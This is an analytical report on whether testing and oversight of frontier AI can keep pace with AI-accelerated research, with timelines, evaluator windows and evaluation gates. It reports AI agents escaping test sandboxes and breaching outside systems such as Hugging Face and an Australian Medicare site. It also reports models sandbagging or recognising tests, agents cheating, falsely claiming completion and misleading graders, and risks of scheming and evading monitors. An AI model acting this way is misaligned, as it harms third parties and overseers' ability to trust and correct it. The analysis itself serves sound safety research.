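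AI is probably making research at Anthropic noticeably faster, but it is much less clear that each gain is leading to a larger one. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. For a year, a company that just got a single large boost from AI assistants would show much the same curve as one at the start of a runaway loop. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in that assessment.

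## How long it takes to test a model and fix what is found

At recent doubling times, a developer with a twofold safety buffer has three to four months to complete an oversight cycle. Developers seldom publish how long a full cycle takes, but dates are available for many of its parts. These dates suggest that a cycle with thorough outside testing takes about three months. Some faults went unnoticed for weeks or months before anyone started to repair them.

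### The stages of a cycle

An oversight cycle has eight stages. People build a test, draw out the model's full ability, run the test and interpret the result. Then they design a fix, retrain the model or change the safeguards around it, check that the fix works, and decide whether to go ahead.

The early stages can overlap. Developers can build tests before the model exists, and they can test copies of it for hacking and biology skills at the same time. They can also give testers unfinished versions while training continues. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, and outside testers worked on a series of snapshots starting in early March 2024, about ten weeks before release. But the finished model may differ from the one they tested. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier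 AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model can change significantly even in the last four weeks before release.

The later stages mostly have to be done in sequence, because nobody can fix a fault before finding it or check a fix before making it.

Building a good test can take longer than all the steps that follow. Nine months passed between METR's warning that its tasks were nearly saturated and its release of harder ones. METR also had other work, so building the tasks may have taken less time, but everyone who relied on the measure still had to wait the full nine months. At the 89-day doubling rate, that is about three doublings.

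Drawing out a model's full ability takes time because its score depends on the instructions, tools and number of attempts it gets. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, at first required tests every three months. In 2024, the company finished one round three days late and thought the delay had improved the tests, though some still lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. Anthropic (2026) says it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

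Tests that involve people or laboratory experiments take the longest to run. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said it had become hard to judge whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time the results are ready.

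Anthropic also tested whether its automated method of finding ways past its bioweapon filters could match outsiders, whom it pays for each way they find. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the outsiders' results came from contests between 20 April and 11 September, a period of nearly five months. At the 89-day doubling rate, the time horizon roughly triples over such a period.

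Extra staff can speed up some of this work, but they can't always make a result easier to interpret. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more often than researchers realise. Models could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, either on someone's instructions or by their own choice, so a low score might mean that the model lacks the skill or is hiding it. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but admits that its ways of measuring whether models recognise them are imperfect.

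Checking a fix can be quick if the developer has a record of the original fault. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI improved its monitoring and tested it by replaying the agents' recorded activity. In the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is good evidence about that incident, but it can't show whether the monitoring would catch a different one.

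Fixed sets of tests have the same limitation. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on OpenAI's methods, explains that the company uses them to compare generations of models and to check that fixes work. Models can learn to recognise these tests, which cover only known risks.

Some safeguards take far longer than any of these stages, so developers must start on them before they find a fault. Clymer, Duan and colleagues write in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. They don't break this figure down, but it is plausible for protection against the most capable hackers, which they expect to take years. In two years, the time horizon would grow 64-fold if it doubled every four months, and almost 300-fold if it doubled every 89 days. Clymer and colleagues call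 it "adaptation lag" when safety measures and government oversight fall behind in this way.

### How much time outside testers get

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests of serious risks. In one to three weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues, testers can try existing tests and basic attacks, which often reveal only obvious weaknesses. Testers usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat a test that failed.

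Testers have often had less than three weeks. The table gives some of the durations that miclchen collected from developers' and testers' reports.

| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
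| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

An AI model did the research for this list, and miclchen checked only some of the entries. The list leaves out every model whose developer didn't publish a duration, and it mixes the time testers had access with the time they spent testing. METR confirms that it had access to GPT-5 four weeks (20 working days) before the release. The other times in the table are all much shorter.

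Testers had the least time with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, received its first version of the model twelve days before the release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time. By comparison, OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before releasing the model in March 2023.

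Capability doesn't grow fast enough during the tests to explain these short windows. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, it grows by about 6% in a week and 24% in four weeks. A developer with a twofold buffer could give testers the full 20 working days and use less than a third of the buffer. The drawbacks are mainly commercial, because the company has to supervise the testers for longer and may have to delay the release.

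That would change if automated research sped progress up as much as Davidson and Houlden's median estimates imply. Capability would then double about every eleven days and grow almost sixfold in the same four weeks, so it would exceed even a fourfold buffer before testers finished one round.

Testers can save some time with deeper access to a model. For example, if they can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, they need fewer runs to get a statistically reliable result. But Charnock and colleagues point out that testers also need time to use the extra access, so it can't fully replace a longer testing period.

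A more promising change is to let testers start work before a release date is near. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will work inside the company with its training data, unfinished models and monitoring systems, and that METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. METR had already done similar work inside Anthropic. This arrangement also addresses a gap that Clymer and colleagues described in 2025, when government institutes tested models only before outside release and couldn't follow the stronger models that companies used internally.

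### Delays in the 2026 incidents

Tests are useful only for faults that someone thinks to look for. For other faults, the cycle begins when somebody notices that something has gone wrong. Several incidents in 2026 give an idea of how long that can take, if we distinguish when a fault occurred, when the developer detected it and when the developer told others.

The best-documented case concerns an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. In Australian time, they ran as follows:

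- On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending entered the site without permission.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of past activity that covered billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site.
- On 11 September, the agency's staff saw the email in a daily check of the inbox.
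- On 15 September, they confirmed that the site had a security hole.

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to July, but the released documents support the June date. The breach went undetected for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a total of 84 days rather than 83, because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

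After the email, the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials. KBIA reports that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. The prime minister announced the breach two days later, 97 days after it happened.

Each delay affected different people. OpenAI didn't know about the incident until August, so it couldn't learn from it before then. From August to September, OpenAI could work on its own safeguards, but the agency still had no reason to look for a hole in the website. Under a reporting framework that OpenAI published on 16 September, cases that affect third parties go on a "Slow Track", though the company intends to publish a first notice of them as soon as possible. Tom's Hardware notes that the framework appears to allow such delays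 for security reasons. The owner of a vulnerable system should be told promptly, even when it is sensible to withhold technical details from the public.

Anthropic's breaches are harder to time. On 30 July, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached outside systems during security tests. The earliest happened in April, three to four months before the disclosure, but no detection date is public, so there is no way to tell how much of that time passed before Anthropic knew. The same uncertainty applies to Google, which confirmed in September that it had an incident in May.

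Anthropic's case gives a rough idea of how long a repair can take. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, the company stopped outside security tests of unreleased models for "several weeks" and had resumed them by 31 August. By then it had built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, so it was working at an emergency pace.

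The table converts these delays into doublings of the time horizon. The ranges for Anthropic allow for any date in April.

| Delay | Days | Doublings at the 89-day rate | Doublings at a four-month rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare site, entry to OpenAI's internal record | 54 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Medicare site, entry to OpenAI's email | 83 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Medicare site, entry to public announcement | 97 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
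| Anthropic, first breach to disclosure | 91–120 | 1.0–1.3 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Anthropic, first breach to resumed testing | 123–152 | 1.4–1.7 | 1.0–1.2 |

These figures estimate how much capability would grow during each delay if the trend held. They don't measure how much more dangerous the original fault became. At the 89-day rate, a twofold buffer would have run out before Anthropic resumed testing, while a fourfold buffer would have been enough.

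Other gaps lasted longer. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 11 months in its contractors' conversations with its models, a total of 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). Eleven months is almost four doublings at the 89-day rate. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) reports that OpenAI models in training shared an unauthorised message board for months, and that the company found it only after the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents with public dates may not be typical. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents at the company that showed a loss of control.

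Detection can become much faster once a company watches for a particular kind of fault. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got past the barriers meant to keep it off the internet. Business Today reports that the new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is 18 minutes in total, down from 54 days. But IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's own account, says that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its strongest models for 11 days. Almost all of the remaining delay was therefore in the response.

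The September fault was in OpenAI's network, which engineers can correct without retraining a model. A fault in the model itself would probably take longer to fix. Suppose outside testers take four weeks to find a fault, the developer takes four weeks to correct it, and the testers take another four to check the new version. In those 84 days, capability almost doubles at the 89-day doubling rate. If the fault first goes unnoticed for 54 days, as the Medicare breach did, capability grows almost threefold before the fix is ready.

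### When to test again

Until recently, developers could manage without strict rules about when to test. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that slow human work left natural gaps between releases that gave researchers time to study new capabilities, design better tests and prepare defences. As those gaps shrink, the rule for when to start the next round of tests matters more. Developers have based this rule on the calendar, growth in effective compute, and the capabilities a model reaches.

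Calendar rules are the easiest to follow, but they don't adjust for how fast models improve. When the time horizon doubled every seven months, it could grow about 1.3-fold between tests under Anthropic's original three-month interval. With the later six-month interval and a doubling time of 89 days, it can grow fourfold. Anthropic had a good reason to lengthen the interval, because a hurried test may miss what a model can do. A developer who wants to test both often and well has to start each round before the last one ends, which takes more staff. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has instead required a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. In May, the company also revised how it updates its assessment of individual models between reports.

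Rules that schedule tests by growth in effective compute make them more frequent as development speeds up. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, and also after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. At Davidson's lower growth rate of fivefold a year, a sixfold increase takes about 13 months and a doubling about five. At his higher rate of a hundredfold a year, they take less than five months and about eight weeks, but each test would still take as long to run as at the lower rate.

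Anthropic's early policy also required tests to give warning while a dangerous capability was a sixfold increase in compute away. In 2024, the company admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to do this, and that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, so it was relying on that smoothness instead of a measured buffer. It thought it might need numerical predictions later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

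A rule that counts only the computation used in training would also have missed much of the progress in 2025. The large gains that year came mostly without bigger training runs, according to the scientists who lead the International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by 30 countries. Effective compute is supposed to include better methods, but somebody has to estimate how much computation each method is worth.

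The third approach is to act when a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. This ties the rule to the danger itself, but developers still need regular tests to know when a model has reached the threshold, and even then they may not be able to tell. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. When it released Claude Opus 4.6, it judged that the model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. When unsure, it has sometimes applied the stricter safeguards, which is a sensible precaution.

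Some thresholds refer directly to the speed of progress. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two, with one part for AI that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher and another for AI that could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. In the 2026 policy, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement, which is a much higher bar because the overall pace rises far less than individual productivity.

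Of all these rules, a speed threshold comes closest to measuring whether a smooth curve has become too steep, but speed takes time to measure. Even with about a year of data, METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only roughly. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar problem. One sign of its highest level of AI self-improvement was that new generations of models arrived in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, and that this pace lasted several months. In three months at that speed, AI would make fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before anyone could confirm that a model had crossed the threshold. The framework also listed an earlier warning sign, an AI agent better than human research scientists.

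The rules also need revising. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A rule like this doesn't depend on a forecast of how fast capability will grow, because the run can't continue until the documents are ready. Its value does depend on the quality of those documents, which OpenAI accepts can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

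Public reviews are slower. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In a year, the time horizon grows eightfold if it doubles every four months, and about seventeenfold at the 89-day rate. An annual audit can still be useful for checking whether a company follows its own procedures, which change more slowly than its models, but it is much less useful as evidence of what the newest model can do.

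The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, when reasoning models were new and their importance was uncertain. Before the year was over, the report's leaders decided to publish shorter updates between the yearly editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the time horizon grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours between January and August.

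## Whether AI can speed up oversight as fast as research

Google DeepMind's plan can work however much AI progress accelerates in calendar time, if safety work accelerates just as much. If AI made both capability and safety research ten times as fast, a year's worth of progress would arrive in about five weeks, but developers would also get a year's worth of safety work done in that time.

If AI speeds up oversight as much as research, people could still learn from each system in turn even if progress is very fast. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking in safety work. AI would begin by assisting human researchers and then take on increasingly complex tasks. The paper describes this transition as a period of elevated risk, when people will have little time to make decisions and will need efficient ways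 to verify the AI's work.

### The limit set by human work

If people must do 20% of the work in a six-month oversight cycle themselves, such as interpreting ambiguous results and deciding whether to go ahead, their part takes 1.2 months. The cycle can't be shorter than that, however much AI helps. If AI does the other 80% ten times as fast, that part shrinks from 4.8 months to about half a month. The whole cycle then takes 1.7 months, 3.6 times as fast as before. But if research is also ten times as fast, each cycle spans 2.8 times as much progress as it used to.

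Suppose AI speeds up both research and its own part of the cycle by a factor of g, while people do the remaining share, h, at their old pace. Progress per cycle then rises by a factor of 1 + h(g − 1). The table sets h at 20% and assumes capability originally doubled every six months, so a twofold safety buffer covered exactly one cycle.

| Speed-up from AI | Length of cycle | Progress per cycle, compared with before | Growth in capability during a cycle |
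|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 1 | 2-fold |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 1.2 | 2.3-fold |
| 5 times | 2.2 months | 1.8 | 3.5-fold |
| 10 times | 1.7 months | 2.8 | 7-fold |
| 30 times | 1.4 months | 6.8 | 111-fold |

Small speed-ups do little harm, but at thirty times the old pace no realistic buffer would be large enough. Better AI overseers can't solve this, because once research runs more than five times as fast, more progress happens during the 1.2 months of human work than used to happen in the whole cycle, even if AI does its part instantly. Developers could instead reduce the human share. With a tenfold speed-up and a fourfold buffer, people could do at most 11% of the original cycle, or about 20 days out of six months.

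The same arithmetic applies to capability research. If people also had to do 20% of that work, and AI did the rest ten times as fast, research would speed up only 3.6-fold, the same as oversight. Whichever needs more human work would speed up less. People will probably remain in oversight for longer, because a company can let AI take over a research task as soon as the results are good enough, but handing over all of its oversight would mean trusting AI to judge AI.

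*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times as fast before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and depend more on engineering than on new insights. The author made this rough forecast after about a week's thought and asks readers to take it lightly.

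Comparing the two speeds is also difficult in principle. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* notes that there is no objective scale for matching progress in one field with progress in the other, and that one field may need more research. Equal hours of work or equal numbers of papers would therefore not be enough. Developers still have to ask whether a checked fix will be ready before the buffer runs out.

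### What automated safety researchers have achieved

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) asks whether models that already help build their successors can help alignment researchers just as much. Several experiments this year suggest that they can, at least on some problems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced faults such as political bias in other models with very little human involvement.

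In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will face a similar problem when they supervise AI more capable than themselves. According to Fist and Khan, who work on AI policy at the Institute for Progress, the agents improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. Both groups had five to seven days.

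The most detailed evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested AI agents on ten known faults, including deception, invented facts, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. It then shared its score with the other agents and tried again.

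The evaluator scored each method on three to five public tests, measuring how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. The agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on an extra test that the agents didn't know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

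Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, for ideas on seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point didn't improve their results.

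The comparison was uneven, and Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct one. The agents could learn from each result and try again, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing how those ideas performed. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. The experiment does show that agents can search through many possible fixes cheaply, which matters more for the length of a cycle than whether their ideas are better than people's.

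A further trial came closer to a developer's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This early version had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The scores came from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through simulated scenarios to provoke bad behaviour.

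Sixty hours is very fast for designing a fix, training a model with it and checking the result against existing tests, but other stages of the cycle would take as long as before. In the earlier example of an 84-day cycle, cutting the developer's four-week repair to 60 hours would shorten the cycle to about 58 days, making it only 1.4 times as fast.

The method also needs an existing test of the fault for agents to optimise against. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no such test when a fault is new, or was too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's faults from those of earlier ones, and using AI to turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test. These tools could shorten the slowest stages of the cycle, but they are still proposals. Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals" and says it did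 not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### What happens to human review

Software development offers some evidence of how people cope when AI gives them more work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed per month. The company met the goal after ten months.

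By then, developers were proposing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to deal with. The company coped mainly by moving review to AI:

| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
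| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

On these figures, the number of changes with human comments grew about 1.7-fold, while the number without them roughly quadrupled. People's share of the work fell because they looked closely at a smaller fraction of the changes. They didn't get faster, and AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to completion.

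He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before and completed about the same share of those they proposed. But these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems, and the study covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

This is fairly encouraging for ordinary bugs, which often show up when people use the software, but less so for AI safety, where a fault may cause no trouble until the model is in a position to do serious harm. A safety team under the same pressure could keep its cycle short by approving more work without close inspection, and its records would show oversight keeping pace with research. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

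### Bootstrapping from one system to the next

Some researchers hope to have each aligned system help align its successor, an approach known as bootstrapping. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. Developers first confirm that an AI research agent isn't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Many copies of this agent then work with people to align the next agent and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low and well supported, the new agent joins the workforce that will assess its successor. People do less of the research each time, until the agents are better than people at all of it and take it over.

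Bootstrapping depends on smooth progress, because an agent can be expected to align only a successor that is not much more capable than itself. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was a limited trial of one such step. But faster progress means more steps in a given period, each with some chance of going wrong. If each step has a 2% chance of an unnoticed failure, the chance of at least one failure in 20 steps is about a third. Those 20 steps would take almost seven years at one every four months, but only about nine months at one every two weeks.

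**Results that people can't check.** Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are most concerned about honest mistakes. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies. People are often bad at such judgments, so an agent that learns from human approval will learn to make the mistakes that people tend to miss. It may also make mistakes no human would make, which reviewers won't know to look for.

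Combining the evidence is just as difficult. If ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a scheming agent and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it only about once in a thousand times. If their errors all come from one shared assumption, all ten will miss it half the time. Copies of a single model share their training and many blind spots, so ten studies by those copies may provide little more evidence than one. Faster safety research would then produce more papers without making the conclusion much more reliable.

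In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because developers might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. They see two possible solutions. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can check, and learn to predict when the agents' skill will carry over. Or they could break a difficult judgment into easier parts, for example by having two AI systems debate until a person needs to judge only the decisive point. Neither approach yet deals well with errors that many studies share.

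They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that capture its findings. People could then check these studies instead of the whole literature. This would directly reduce the human share of the cycle, as long as the condensed studies didn't leave out important evidence.

The AI assistant may itself be misaligned. If it is scheming, it could sabotage the research, and its successor might then inherit the problem. Current models sometimes cheat, though usually clumsily. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts.

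Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor check all 1,601 records of their agents' work for cheating, including the agents' written reasoning about their next steps. The monitor found cheating in 39 records, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by luck, which one described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success.

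This shows that models' written reasoning was still readable enough in 2026 to expose some misconduct. Bowkis and colleagues also observe that misalignment is often easy to catch in current models because they state their intentions in their reasoning. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Pachocki is also concerned that monitoring is becoming less reliable, so this advantage may not last.

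Developers could also lose readable reasoning by accident. Google DeepMind warns in its plan that training a model on a monitor's verdicts may teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. If reasoning became unreadable, people would have to find other evidence of what an agent intended, and their share of the cycle would probably grow when it needed to shrink.

**Some experiments need real time.** The agents in Anthropic's study could try many ideas because each training run took only half an hour. Five agents working in parallel could finish 150 such runs in about 15 hours. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked on its own for a week, the same five agents would need 30 weeks to test 150 fixes. With enough chips, a developer could run all 150 tests at once, but each round would still take a week, and the agents would need several rounds to learn from the results.

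Chen and colleagues expect this to become more of a problem as models take on longer tasks, so they think alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Developers could train a model to predict which fixes will work, then run long experiments only on the most promising ones. That would avoid many experiments, but developers would still have to wait for the final one.

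### Bowman's *Checklist* and the work both fields share

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) offers a way to use AI's help despite these problems. Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, divides the future into three stages. In the first, people prepare. In the second, which he calls "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", AI can do the work of human researchers but isn't yet dramatically better than they are, so people can still broadly follow what it does. In the third, AI is far beyond people and acts too quickly for them to keep up.

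Alignment doesn't have to be perfect at the start of the second stage, because developers would not yet be trusting AI with the most important decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it became a catastrophe. Bowman also wants safeguards outside the model that can contain it even if it tries to cause harm. These points are a good answer to the worry that bootstrapping needs a perfectly trustworthy assistant from the beginning. They don't fully answer the worry about honest mistakes, because a contained assistant can still produce convincing but wrong research.

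By the end of the second stage, however, developers must have completely solved alignment, or a related problem such as ensuring that AI always accepts correction. Bowman thinks people are unlikely to recover from major errors once the third stage begins. His plan therefore depends on how long the second stage lasts. If that stage covered a sixteenfold rise in capability, or four doublings, developers would have 16 months if each doubling took four months. At the eleven-day doubling time implied by Davidson and Houlden's median estimates, they would have 44 days, barely enough for one cycle's 1.2 months of human work.

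*The Checklist* anticipates much of this. It warns that the second stage could end abruptly if advances in AI research started to speed up further advances. It also expects fixed safety buffers to become unsustainable, because new techniques will keep improving models between rounds of testing. Developers would have to assess every significant advance with fast, mostly automatic tests. Bowman's plan reduces the amount of human work, but he doubts that developers would trust AI to change their systems freely, so engineers' time would still limit how fast much of the work could be done.

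The strongest case that AI can speed up oversight as fast as research is Google DeepMind's point that safety and capability researchers share many tasks, so AI should help both. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* includes a related argument that the obstacles to alignment are often also obstacles to capability. For example, if AI produces research that nobody can trust, a company will also have trouble using it to build better models.

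But sharing most tasks doesn't guarantee that AI will speed up safety work as much as capability research. Suppose 90% of safety work consists of tasks that AI can do ten times as fast, and the other 10% is judgment that people must still provide. Safety work would then go only about five times as fast, while capability research would go ten times as fast if it needed no such judgment. David Demitri Africa, an alignment researcher, expects senior researchers with good judgment to become much more valuable as AI makes it easy to carry out their ideas. That makes sense, and it also means their time will be harder to replace.

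Capability researchers also get more direct feedback than safety researchers, because they can usually try a new method and measure the result. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* compares safety research to testing a drug when the most direct test may kill the patient. Safer tests are less direct, so they leave more room for error. A reader of Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that capability researchers can ultimately check their progress against objective measures such as revenue, and can recover from a failure and try again.

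Carlsmith's answer is to start by automating the parts of safety research that have good feedback. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he proposes using AI for a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate AI's work, including ways to detect scheming and make models easier to understand. Researchers could then use the improved methods to automate the more conceptual work, where experiments give less guidance. He calls this a "one-two punch" in a talk on automating alignment. The order is sensible because it uses the kind of research AI already does well to reduce the need for human judgment in the rest. Chen and colleagues' results support the first step, but there is much less evidence for the second.

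How far this could go depends on what the remaining alignment problems are like. In the easy case described in *Could we automate AI alignment research*, people already know how to do the work and just need millions more hours of it, which AI could supply. In the hard case, nobody yet knows what a solution would look like, and the problem gets rapidly harder as AI becomes more capable. The essay concludes that alignment research could then keep up only if people limited progress in capabilities.

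## Slowing development to the pace of oversight

If people can't test and repair AI systems any faster, developers can delay the next system. In Davidson and Houlden's median simulation, the company's software doubles in quality about every eleven days, so it would use up a fourfold safety buffer in 22 days. To stay within the buffer, the company would then have to stop development for about three months, the length of a thorough oversight cycle, to test and fix its systems.

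Even with that drastic slowdown, the software would still double about every 57 days on average, compared with every three months before AI took over the research. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, similarly think that, with the right preparation, people might manage the risks of automated research while the AI field as a whole still advances faster than it does today.

### What an evaluation gate does

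An evaluation gate is a rule that development may not continue until a model passes a specified set of tests. A pause, by contrast, can end on a date chosen in advance, regardless of test results.

If every AI system must pass an evaluation before it may help build its successor, and passing always takes at least a month, this gate also sets a minimum generation time. Ord doesn't apply his result to evaluation gates, but it seems to imply that a gate of this kind would rule out a vertical asymptote.

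The rule needs a limit on the size of each step as well as a gate, because a gate still lets each step be larger than the one before. A developer might pass every test in March and return in April with a model far too capable for its safeguards to contain.

Rearranging the earlier formula for the longest safe cycle gives the fastest growth that both limits allow. If each gate takes at least T months and each step is at most b-fold, capability can't double more often than once every T/log₂(b) months. With three-month gates and fourfold steps, capability can double every month and a half at most, which is 256-fold growth in a year. With six-month gates and twofold steps, it can grow at most fourfold in a year.

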